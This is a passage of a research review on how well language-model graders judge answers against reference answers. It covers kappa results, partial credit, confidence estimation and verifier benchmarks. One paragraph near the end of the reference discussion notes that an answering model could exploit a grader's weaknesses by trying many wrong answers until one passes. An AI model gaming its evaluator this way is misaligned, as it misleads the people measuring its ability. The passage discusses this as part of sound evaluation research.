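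Graded examples are much less useful when they come from a different dataset. Seuti and Ray Choudhury collected 14 datasets of graded essays and short answers and used them to test GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all now well behind the best models. They measured agreement with human marks using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for marks on a scale that counts an error of two marks four times as much as an error of one. When the prompt used examples from a set of science answers and the models marked short English writing tasks, kappa fell by 9% to 17%, depending on the model. When the examples were graded essays and the models marked short-answer sets, it fell by 13% to 76%.

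### Language models with and without the reference

In 2024, Gerd Kortemeyer tested GPT-4 on SciEntsBank and Beetle, with and without the reference answers. Seuti and Ray Choudhury report that GPT-4 did well on SciEntsBank but struggled on Beetle with answers that contradicted the reference. Leaving out the reference made it slightly more accurate. They suggest that GPT-4 was relying on what it already knew.

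That explanation is plausible, because GPT-4 could answer most school science questions itself. A reference adds little for such a grader, and may do harm if the grader requires answers to match its exact wording. But the result is almost no evidence about how a reference affects a grader that cannot answer the question. GPT-4 was also a very early model by today's standards, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

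Some kinds of marking are very hard for weaker models, even when they have the reference. *SAS-Bench* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,030 questions in nine subjects from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. Experts divided each of 4,109 answers into steps and marked every step. Sixteen language models then did the same, with the question, the reference and marking guidelines in the prompt. The scores below combine agreement with the experts on the total mark and on the steps. As with kappa, 0 is chance level, but a perfect score is 100.

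| Grader | All questions | History, short answers | Physics, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 81.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.2 | 65.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6 | 54.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 45.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.1 | 37.5 | 41.1 |

Larger models usually did better on average, but in physics the small Qwen3-8B beat both the larger Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger reasoner. Models that were good at solving problems weren't always good at marking them. On short answers in mathematics, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to prove theorems, scored 0.9, barely above chance, while Qwen3-8B scored 46.3. Specialised training may have left the prover unable to follow the marking instructions.

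Language models wrote the student answers in SAS-Bench. Lai and colleagues had models produce good answers by rewriting the reference or answering the question, and many of the bad ones by inserting errors into parts of the reference or filling in steps that had been removed. Bad answers made this way stay close to the reference, so real students' answers could be harder to compare with it.

Small models can do very well when they only have to say whether two answers match. In *The Veln(ia)s is in the Details*, Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues (2025) generated 502 questions in Latvian and 690 in Lithuanian from Wikipedia articles, each with a reference answer. They had language models alter the reference answers according to fixed rules. To create a non-matching answer, a model changed one key detail and left the rest alone, for example changing the date of a declaration of independence from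 1918 to 1920. To create a matching one, it substituted synonyms, added background information or related names, or turned the sentence into an exclamation. Native speakers checked a sample.

Kostiuk and colleagues scored the graders by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that matched the reference with the share of matching answers that the grader accepted. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.99 in both Lithuanian and Latvian. Qwen2.5 7B, about a tenth of the size, scored 0.98 in Lithuanian and 0.97 in Latvian, and Mistral 7B scored 0.95 in both. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.89 and 0.87, respectively, without examples in the prompt, and 0.98 and 0.96 with them. EuroLLM 9B scored only 0.13 and 0.05 without examples because it did not give its verdicts in the required format. With examples, it scored 0.97 in Lithuanian and 0.84 in Latvian.

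The graders could compare an answer with the reference without knowing when Latvia became independent, and Kostiuk and colleagues didn't require the references to be true. The test is therefore unusually close to pure matching. It shows that models with seven or eight billion parameters can do this kind of matching, even in languages with relatively little training text. But this is an easy version of the task, because the rules produce clear-cut answers. A student's answer may be partly right, or right in a way that no rule anticipates.

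### Where grading goes wrong

Language models have a persistent weakness in giving partial credit. Suppose the reference answer is that exercise makes the heart beat faster and breathing deepen, and a student mentions only the heart. A grader that must choose between "match" and "no match" can reject this half answer. A grader that awards marks has to decide how many it deserves, and whether "the body works harder" deserves any, and the reference alone doesn't settle either question. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which language models were good at separating right answers from wrong ones but weak at giving partial credit. In their own tests, kappa on short answers marked on a scale averaged only about 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the model. The prompt they describe contains instructions, examples, the question and the student's answer, but they don't list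 a reference answer, so these figures are evidence about marking in general more than about matching.

Models can also be consistently too generous. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a study of Finnish students' answers in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave higher marks than the human grader, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.44. Clear instructions reduce such problems by telling the grader what earns marks. When Lai and colleagues removed the marking guidelines from their prompts, the graders performed worse on most subjects and measures, even though they still had the reference. But instructions only help if the grader understands them, and Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that rubrics often contain specialist terms without explaining them. They designed a grader that asks human experts about the unclear parts.

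Weak graders can also reject valid answers that use unusual words. Suppose a question asks why leaves look green, the reference is "chlorophyll reflects green light", and a student writes "they absorb mostly red and blue". A weak grader is likely to reject this answer, because accepting it requires knowing that the light a leaf doesn't absorb is the light we see. Some of the small models in the Baltic study tended to reject valid answers even though the answers were tidy. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B caught the altered details in Latvian but rejected too many matching answers, and Mistral Nemo 12B often failed to recognise synonyms in Lithuanian. Examples made Mistral 7B worse in Latvian, where it began to miss changed details.

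If graders could tell which of their verdicts were doubtful, people could check only those. Human graders are not very good at this. In the maths and physics study, examiners were more confident than graduates about their maths marking, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy in either group. In physics, the more confident graduates were less accurate.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, looked for a better confidence signal in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On SciEntsBank's test on new subjects, the model was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 58% for a grader that rejected every answer. The researchers do not say whether the model saw the reference answers, so it may have graded without them.

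Cong and colleagues measured the model's confidence in three ways: by asking it how confident it was, by looking at the probability it gave to its verdict, and by checking whether it repeated the verdict when run again. None of the three was reliable enough alone. The best results came from combining them with the answer's length and a measure of how often people had disagreed about similarly worded answers. When the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence were set aside, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. If that figure and the overall accuracy describe the same verdicts, the model was right on only about 41% of the answers set aside, so those would be worth having a person grade.

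However, Cong and colleagues trained the combined measure using human verdicts on about 450 of the test answers, a tenth of the total. The system that decided when to trust the grader was therefore trained on answers from subjects that were new to the grader.

### How far the analogy with strong models goes

When the reference is short and fixed, grading a strong model's answer is the same task as grading a student's. If the reference is 0 J/K and the answer is 2.89 J/K, the grader makes the same comparison whether a schoolchild or a leading AI system wrote the answer. The near-perfect agreement by people with no degree on simple biology questions and the small models' scores in Latvian and Lithuanian are therefore good evidence that weak graders can handle such comparisons.

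The analogy weakens for explanations. The author of a school mark scheme nearly always knows more than the students, and can predict most of the right answers and many of the wrong ones. Examiners also meet to discuss real answers before marking begins. In the maths and physics study, these meetings improved the inexperienced graduates' accuracy far more than the examiners', especially on questions that needed complex strategies. A model that knows more than the author may use a method the author didn't anticipate, make a mistake no student would make, or even give a better answer than the reference. An examiner puzzled by a student's answer can ask the principal examiner, but a principal examiner who also knows less than the answerer may not be able to help.

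The mix of right and wrong answers also changes. On SciEntsBank's new-subject answers, of which 42% are correct, the grader that accepts 3% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones would make roughly as many false acceptances as false rejections. With a model that is right 90% of the time, its false rejections would outnumber its false acceptances by 15 to 1. Recognising correct answers in unfamiliar words therefore matters more when the answerer is strong, and small graders are known to be weak at this.

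In most experiments with language models in this field, the grader was more capable than whoever wrote the answers, which is the reverse of a weak model judging a strong one. GPT-4, for example, knew more science than the schoolchildren whose answers it graded. SAS-Bench includes graders weaker than GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, which wrote many of its answers, but those two models often wrote bad answers on purpose, and a strong model's unintentional mistakes may look quite different. The people without degrees who marked biology are perhaps the closest parallel to a weak grader. But Suto and Nádas did not report how many of the questions those people could have answered themselves, so it is unclear whether they were weaker than the students they graded.

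## How much a correct reference helps a weak grader

A grader that cannot answer a question has nothing reliable to compare a candidate answer with. The argument for using such a grader is that a correct reference supplies the knowledge it lacks, so it only has to compare two answers. If so, on questions with a single correct answer, a grader without the reference should be much more accurate when it can answer the question itself, while a grader with the reference should do about equally well whether or not it can. This argument applies only to correct references. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deals with graders whose own knowledge interferes with following the reference.

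Grading without a reference is hard for weak models because it is nearly the same task as answering. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen models of various sizes the options of exam questions one at a time. A model passed a question only if it marked the right option true and all the others false. The models passed about the same share of questions as they could answer without seeing the options, and the smaller models were, if anything, worse at checking than at answering.

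A more capable grader knows more, but giving a weaker grader the missing information can help more and cost less. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three graders, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a set of statements to check against source documents, the best grader had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% without the document, where guessing gives 50%, while the worst grader reached 77.5% with it. A source document is harder to use than a reference answer because the grader has to find the relevant passage first, but a grader without a reference answer is limited by missing information in the same way.

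Reference-guided grading of chatbots goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials by default, but in only 3 when it had a reference. GPT-4 had written the references itself. Without them, the candidate answers misled it even on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. A reference can therefore help by supplying knowledge or by keeping a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the grader, but only the first matters for a grader that can't solve the problem itself.

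### Questions the grader got wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) recorded which questions each grader could answer, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. A team of financial analysts wrote 160 questions on business and finance, in 80 two-part conversations, and spent about an hour writing and checking each one. One question is about how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The lease runs for two years from April 1, 2023, and the company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The reference spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years and charges nine months of it, or $7,875, to 2023. Since the company has paid only $3,000 by then, the other $4,875 is recorded as owed. A grader that can't apply the accounting rule could easily accept an expense of $3,000, the amount the company paid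 in 2023.

Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a question set built by Zheng and colleagues, after correcting its references. Six models answered all 200 questions. On the finance questions, their accuracy ranged from 35.0% for Gemma 2 2B to 68.1% for GPT-4o, with Qwen 2.5 7B at 46.3%. Human graders, who could see the reference, then gave three verdicts on each of the 1,200 responses. They were told to fail a response if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict, which left 1,036 to grade one at a time. They also formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

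Five of the six models also served as graders. Gemma 2 2B did not, because it could not keep to the required format. Each grader worked without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. For every verdict, the researchers ran the grader five times and took the majority. They showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. The table gives the kappas for the questions the grader itself had answered wrongly.

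| Grader | Pairs: no reference | Pairs: own answer | Pairs: human reference | Single: no reference | Single: own answer | Single: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
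| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, most of these graders were not much better than chance on questions they had got wrong. Using their own wrong answers as references helped little. With the human reference, every grader improved greatly. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest, went from 0.21 to 0.63 on pairs and from 0.08 to 0.56 on single responses. Many of these figures have margins of error around 0.1, and rewording the prompt lowered GPT-4o's 0.81 to 0.67, but the improvements are too large for either to matter.

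On questions the graders had answered correctly, by contrast, GPT-4o's kappa on pairs was already 0.78 without a reference, and it rose to 0.86 with GPT-4o's own answer and 0.92 with the human one. For Phi-4 the figures were 0.67, 0.88 and 0.91, so its own correct answer produced nearly all of the improvement seen with the human reference. The benefit of a model's own answer looks like the steadying effect in the MT-Bench trials, although it was small and inconsistent when the models graded single responses. Writing down an answer first cannot help in this way when the grader doesn't know the answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested a grader in which GPT-4o wrote its own reference before choosing between two answers to a difficult question, and it was right only 56.57% of the time.

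Most of the benefit of a human reference comes from having the correct answer to the question, rather than from experts' clear writing or from a longer prompt making the model more careful. Krumdick and colleagues showed this by testing other references on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Averaged over the five graders, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a random reference from another question, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer, which people had confirmed was correct, and 0.69 with the human reference. On the questions that the individual grader had answered incorrectly, the corresponding figures were 0.22, 0.09, 0.52 and 0.57.

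A small grader with references also did better than a larger one without them. Over all the single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when given the human references, while GPT-4o had 0.47 without any. With references, the five graders' kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, and GPT-4o ranked third, although it was the best of the five at answering the finance questions. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) provides earlier, more limited evidence of the same kind. It describes models that had answered a question wrongly but still graded answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

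The grader's own ability also matters. Krumdick and colleagues tried using the human references with METEOR, a standard formula for measuring word overlap, and got a kappa of only 0.28 on the pairs. The best of five embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are, reached 0.35. Every language model did better with the same references because it was better at comparing answers with them.

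### The gap that remains

Even with a human reference, graders did somewhat worse on questions they could not answer. This is clearest in the pairs because each has exactly one correct response, which keeps the share of correct answers the same for easy and hard questions.

| Grader | Human reference, question answered correctly | Human reference, question answered wrongly | Difference | Difference without a reference |
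|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The reference removed almost all of the difference between the two kinds of question for Llama, and about two thirds of it for Qwen. Yi became much better on both kinds, but the difference between them stayed about the same. The claim that a grader with a reference only has to compare answers is therefore close to right for the better graders and too strong for the weaker ones. Qwen's kappa of 0.63 on these pairs means that it picked the wrong response roughly one time in five, which is a high error rate for a grader that has been given the answer.

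Part of the explanation is probably that these comparisons were hard. The responses were long, and the human graders failed any response whose intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, even if it reached the right result. In the lease question, a grader would have to notice that a response reached $4,875 by an invalid method, which takes some understanding of accounting. If a response left out something that was in the reference, the human graders had to decide whether the omission was crucial. They were unanimous on only 54% of the responses, so even an excellent grader could not have agreed with them perfectly.

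### Small graders and short answers

Chandak and colleagues tested cases in which only the final answer counts. Their cleanest test used the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers are numbers or formulas. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, and the researchers treated the verdicts of Math-Verify, an algebra program, as correct. They used Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, to measure agreement with those verdicts.

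| Grader | Parameters | Reference? | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | No | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | Yes | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | Yes | 0.98 |

Giving DeepSeek V3 the reference raised its pi by 0.26. When both graders had the reference, the larger one, with nearly 400 times as many parameters, was ahead by only 0.01. The small model's reasoning mode was off, so it wasn't solving the problems at length before giving a verdict.

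Math-Verify compares answers with the same references and sometimes rejects correct answers, so a pi of 0.97 shows how closely the small model agreed with an imperfect program. A language model is also unnecessary for grading answers that an algebra program can already handle. Chandak and colleagues didn't report how many of the problems Qwen3 1.7B could solve, so the size of the capability gap is unknown.

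They therefore turned to questions answered in words, which they made by removing the multiple-choice options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (198 very difficult science questions). GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B wrote the answers. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 responses from each set against the references, using web searches and calculators. This took about a minute per response on MMLU-Pro and five minutes per question on GPQA-Diamond, where each question had four responses. They then kept the questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had only one correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

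On both sets, Qwen3 4B with the reference agreed with a human grader nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Larger models from DeepSeek and Meta were within the range of human agreement. All the graders without the reference, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, did worse than the small Qwen3 models did with it. The questions were hard for a model with four billion parameters, since even the best model that Chandak and colleagues tested answered only about 60% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly in this form.

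The choice of grader also had little effect on how the models ranked. When Chandak and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3 4B as the grader, a few models changed places, but none of the changes was statistically significant. They found no sign that graders favoured their own answers.

Older small models were worse at matching. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, did poorly with the same references, and Chandak and colleagues conclude that only more recent language models match reliably. Krumdick and colleagues' graders date from 2024, so today's models of the same size may well leave a smaller gap.

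A model can grade answers against a reference without being able to write an answer itself. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small BERT-type grader that classifies text and cannot hold a conversation. It was trained on examples that each consisted of a question, a candidate answer and a reference. On exam questions in English, Arabic, German, Spanish and French, it gave the right verdict 96.2% to 97.2% of the time after training only in English, and 97.5% to 97.8% after some further training in other languages. The much larger Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B scored between 96.8% and 97.6%. The test was fairly easy, since a simple text-pattern rule scored 88% to 90%, but the results show that a grader needs little general ability for easy matching.

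Other graders have done much worse with a correct reference. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the grader was M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model trained specifically to grade. It had a reference in the language of the response and another in English, but its balanced accuracy on 1,440 responses to multilingual exam questions was only 77.4% (a *J* of about 0.55). A 7B version scored 72.1%.

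The way the researchers used M-Prometheus may be partly to blame. The model scored each response from 1 to 5, and they counted 4 and 5 as "correct", whereas Chandak and colleagues asked their graders only whether the two answers matched. A grader that has to rate quality may take marks off a correct answer for being brief or clumsy. The researchers also counted any verdict they could not read as "incorrect". Whatever the cause, these results show that a grader can be inaccurate even when it has the reference, so a developer has to check a sample of its verdicts.

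### Which mistakes a reference prevents

Without a reference, graders mostly err by being too generous. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mistakes DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini made without references were false acceptances. They think that unaided graders often approve an answer because it looks right, without working through it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports something similar for quality ratings. Twelve graders rated responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses seem good when there is nothing to compare them with.

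Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same tendency in three languages. They first tested how much each grader knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained the reference and where it appeared. Without the reference, graders accepted too many wrong answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings.

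To check whether the reversed verdicts were better, Kranti and Vajjala compared a sample with human judgments and found that the changes generally agreed with them. The 85% is a maximum, so the typical figure may be much lower. If it refers to all the verdicts in a setting, and most of the reversals were corrections, the unaided grader must have been wrong far more often than a coin toss. That can happen when nearly all the answers are wrong and the grader accepts nearly all of them. This could be true of a weak grader facing very hard questions, and its acceptances would then be almost worthless without a reference.

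Krumdick and colleagues found that the human reference reduced both false acceptances and false rejections, averaged over their graders. Greater strictness alone would have increased false rejections. The reference also reduced the graders' tendency to be more lenient towards their own responses, which was strongest when they had no reference or used their own answer as one.

However, the remaining mistakes can lean towards strictness. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, apparently against the official answers. The grader and the humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The grader alone accepted 0.9%, and the humans alone accepted 10.8%. If the human verdicts are correct, the grader accepted 3.2% of the wrong answers (0.9 out of 28.0) and rejected 15% of the correct ones (10.8 out of 72.0). Some of the answers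 it rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

With those error rates, an answerer that was right 90% of the time would score only about 77%, a serious distortion for someone measuring how good a strong model is. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, though, rejecting a correct answer is usually safer than accepting a wrong one, because a person can recheck a rejected answer, whereas nobody is likely to recheck an accepted one.

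### Questions with one answer, graders with one reference

Most of this evidence comes from questions suited to matching against a reference. When Chandak and colleagues removed unsuitable questions from MMLU-Pro, the number of law, psychology and history questions fell sharply, and subjects with numerical answers made up a larger share of the rest. Krumdick and colleagues had their analysts write unambiguous questions, but still excluded one response in seven because the human graders could not settle on a verdict. A grader in everyday use would have to judge such responses too.

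Aided and unaided graders judged the same answers, so the filtering doesn't undermine the comparison between them on the remaining questions. But it limits where the results apply, because a well-informed unaided grader might accept a correct answer that the reference omits, while a grader that only matches answers to the reference would reject it.

For tasks with many acceptable answers, a reference can do harm. Kumar and colleagues gave graders a correct summary of a news article as a reference for judging other summaries. With only the reference, the graders reached a balanced accuracy of 55.2%, no better than the 56.5% they reached with neither the reference nor the article. Giving them the article alone raised their precision, the share of their complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries can select different facts, and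 a grader given one of them may treat every difference as an error. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

A harder objection is that the human graders relied on the references too. Krumdick and colleagues told theirs to grade "as if the reference is correct" and to note any error separately. Chandak and colleagues say that a person can grade such specialised questions only by comparing responses with the reference. The human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of language models as graders, were also told to accept any answer equivalent to one of the references. High agreement in these studies therefore shows that a model applies a reference as a person would. It is evidence of correctness only if the reference is right. In the legal study, two researchers without specialised legal expertise reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other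 using the official answers and the relevant legal documents, but they would have agreed just as well about a mistaken official answer.

One of the finance questions shows how this can count against an unaided grader. It asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a $183.16 million class of securities, given an appraised value of $550.75 million. The reference first subtracts from the appraised value about $20 million that the issuer must retain, and gets 34.53%. Dividing by the full appraised value gives 33.3%. An unaided grader that accepts 33.3% disagrees with the human verdict, even if some analysts would calculate it that way.

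Mistakes in the references could even produce the main pattern in Krumdick and colleagues' results. If a reference is wrong and GPT-4o's answer is right, the question counts as one that GPT-4o missed, and its sound unaided verdicts count as errors. The arithmetic shows how many mistakes this would take. Suppose that GPT-4o really grades both groups of questions equally well, and that a share *e* of the questions it "missed" have a wrong reference that reverses the labels of both responses in a pair. Kappa then shrinks by a factor of about

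1 − 2*e*

An *e* of about 0.31 would be needed to lower GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.30. GPT-4o missed 61 of the 200 questions, so 19 of the 200 references would have to be wrong, with GPT-4o right on all 19. That is possible but seems unlikely, since experts had checked the answers repeatedly. Phi-4's kappa fell from 0.67 to −0.08. To explain that drop, more than half of the questions it missed would need a wrong reference, which is not credible. Shared mistakes may exaggerate the benefit of a reference, but they cannot account for most of it.

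Shared wording could also exaggerate the benefit, because the model and the human graders read the same reference text. When the model instead received GPT-4o's verified answers, which were worded differently from the human graders' references, average kappa was 0.61 instead of 0.69. Shared wording could account for that whole difference, but 0.61 is still well above the 0.46 of unaided grading.

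Finally, the answerers in these studies were ordinary models answering benchmark questions, and none was trying to fool the grader. An error rate measured on their answers is an average, so it won't describe the answers of a model that looks for the grader's weaknesses. If a grader accepts 3% of wrong answers and an answerer can try 50 different ones, each with an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one will pass 78% of the time. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matching scores for this reason, since a model that does well only when a language model grades it deserves suspicion.

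## Which matching cases still need a capable grader

Graders that have a correct reference agree about most answers and make most of their mistakes on a few. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. The graders saw each question, the answer and the verified reference. The study varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which gave 60 combinations of grader and settings. All 60 reached the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and 47 answers accounted for 79% of the errors.

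Overall accuracy therefore depends mainly on easy cases. If 90% of the answers in a test are easy, a grader that guesses on the rest still scores about 95%. To learn where a weak grader fails, researchers have to collect difficult cases on purpose, usually by looking for answers that graders disagree on.

### Tests built from disagreements

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built an ordinary test and a hard one from 41 existing question sets. The ordinary test, also called VerifyBench, has 1,000 questions, each with a reference, one correct answer and one wrong answer. The references are split equally among numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and text. At least two people graded every answer. For the hard test, VerifyBench-Hard, five strong graders marked about 1.45 million answers from 18 models, and the researchers looked for those on which the graders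 split three to two. People graded 2,000 of these, and 1,000 went into the test.

GPT-4o mini gave the right verdict on 92.9% of the ordinary answers and 72.3% of the hard ones. The selection guarantees much of that drop, because Yan and colleagues chose hard answers on which five graders had split three to two. With those verdicts, the five could average at most 60%. They average 60.6% on the hard test, evidently because they changed a few verdicts when they graded the answers again. Scores also depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. Larger graders tended to accept wrong answers, so 709 of the 1,000 hard answers are wrong, and a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%.

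*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar filter to build VerifierBench. It started with 1.3 million answers from more than 50 models and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest with several different prompts, and people graded the answers on which its verdicts still varied. The test set has about 2,800 answers, drawn mainly from this last group. These comparisons are difficult, but the set leaves out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers without a clear tolerance, which are among the most ambiguous to grade.

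Another, unrelated benchmark is also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). It has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, like those set in university courses and academic competitions. One model, QwQ-32B, answered all of them and got 45% right. The test is hard because it uses specialist notation and because the answers, with their reasoning, run to thousands of words. Li and colleagues didn't filter for disagreement. SCI-VerifyBench, from another team, contains 2,500 answers to scientific questions.

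Selecting cases where graders disagree misses any answer that every grader misjudges in the same way, so that answer never reaches the people who might notice the mistake. Liu and colleagues treated agreement among the three Qwen models as a sign that a case was trivial. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of their 60 combinations agreed on it. If every small grader rejected a correct answer because of its form, the first test would leave it out, and the second would mislabel it if the larger graders rejected it too. Hard tests are good for comparing graders and finding out what confuses them, but they can't supply the error rates *a* and *r* for ordinary use.

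### How much size matters

For the graders that Zhao and colleagues compared, the scores on each of four of these benchmarks are more informative than the averages. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Grader | VerifyBench (Yan) | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6 | 70.8 | 46.7 | 61.5 | 57.4 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 65.8 |
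| xVerify-8B | 92.0 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.4 | 90.4 | 83.6 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, benchmarks' own prompts | 96.3 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 4B with code rules | 96.4 | 92.4 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 | – | 92.7 (three tests) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with code rules | 96.8 | 92.4 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

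A grader that rejects every answer would score 50% on the first test and about 71% on the second, and exact match does no better. Its average of 57% therefore reflects how many wrong answers the tests contain.

Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, scores the same as GPT-5.4 Mini on VerifyBench-Hard and about three points lower on SCI-VerifyBench and VerifierBench. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, which is the same size but can run calculations and convert units, does even better. It averages 92.7% on the three tests for which it has results, compared with 93.0% for the best system in the table.

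The code rules help the small model more than the large one. Zhao and colleagues' system has 63 of them, and each applies only under strict conditions; otherwise the language model grades the answer. Together the rules settled 2,665 of the 8,295 answers, always in agreement with the benchmarks' labels, and corrected 149 of GPT-5.4 Mini's mistakes. Obvious shortcuts, such as accepting any final answer identical to the reference, did slightly worse than no rules. The successful rules took some skill to write, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote them from examples of earlier mistakes. Qwen3 4B with these rules therefore still depends on a capable model, but only to write the rules in advance.

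Graders get much worse below about four billion parameters. On the ordinary test, Yan and colleagues measured 81.1% for Qwen3 1.7B, 92.0% for the 4B model, 94.0% for the 8B and 95.8% for the 32B. The largest model in the family, with 235 billion parameters, scored 93.8%. Without the references, it scored 80.2%, slightly less than the 1.7B model scored with them. Size isn't a reliable guide across model families, since Llama 3.1 8B scored only 73.1%.

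How a developer sets up a grader can matter more than its size. Yan and colleagues report 72.4% for Qwen3 4B on VerifyBench-Hard, while Zhao and colleagues report 90.4%. The second figure leaves out 22 of the 1,000 answers, too few to explain the 18-point gap. The prompts may be part of the reason, since Yan and colleagues told their graders to ignore units and whether an answer was approximate. Those instructions could lead a grader to accept wrong answers, and most of the answers on this test are wrong.

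Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, also found little difference between a small grader and a very large one when each checked whether answers to ambiguous questions matched any of several references. In a preliminary comparison on several sets of answers, the accuracy of Qwen3 4B and the 235B model differed by 1.4% on average. The small model was usually stricter, and was particularly likely to reject correct answers with unexpected wording. VerifyBench-Hard, by contrast, is full of wrong answers because larger graders readily accepted them.

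### What goes wrong, and what would fix it

Yan and colleagues broke down the results on their ordinary test by answer type. Some types include only about 60 answers, so differences of a few points mean little, but the weaker graders clearly have more trouble with some types than others.

| Reference answer | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole number | 96.9 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 65.6 |
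| Several numbers | 96.8 | 87.1 | 79.0 | 62.9 |
| Formula | 91.5 | 84.6 | 67.7 | 56.9 |
| Equation | 87.5 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 60.9 |
| One multiple-choice option | 99.4 | 98.2 | 92.1 | 59.2 |
| Several options | 98.2 | 94.1 | 78.0 | 49.4 |
| Text with a specific term | 93.6 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 59.0 |
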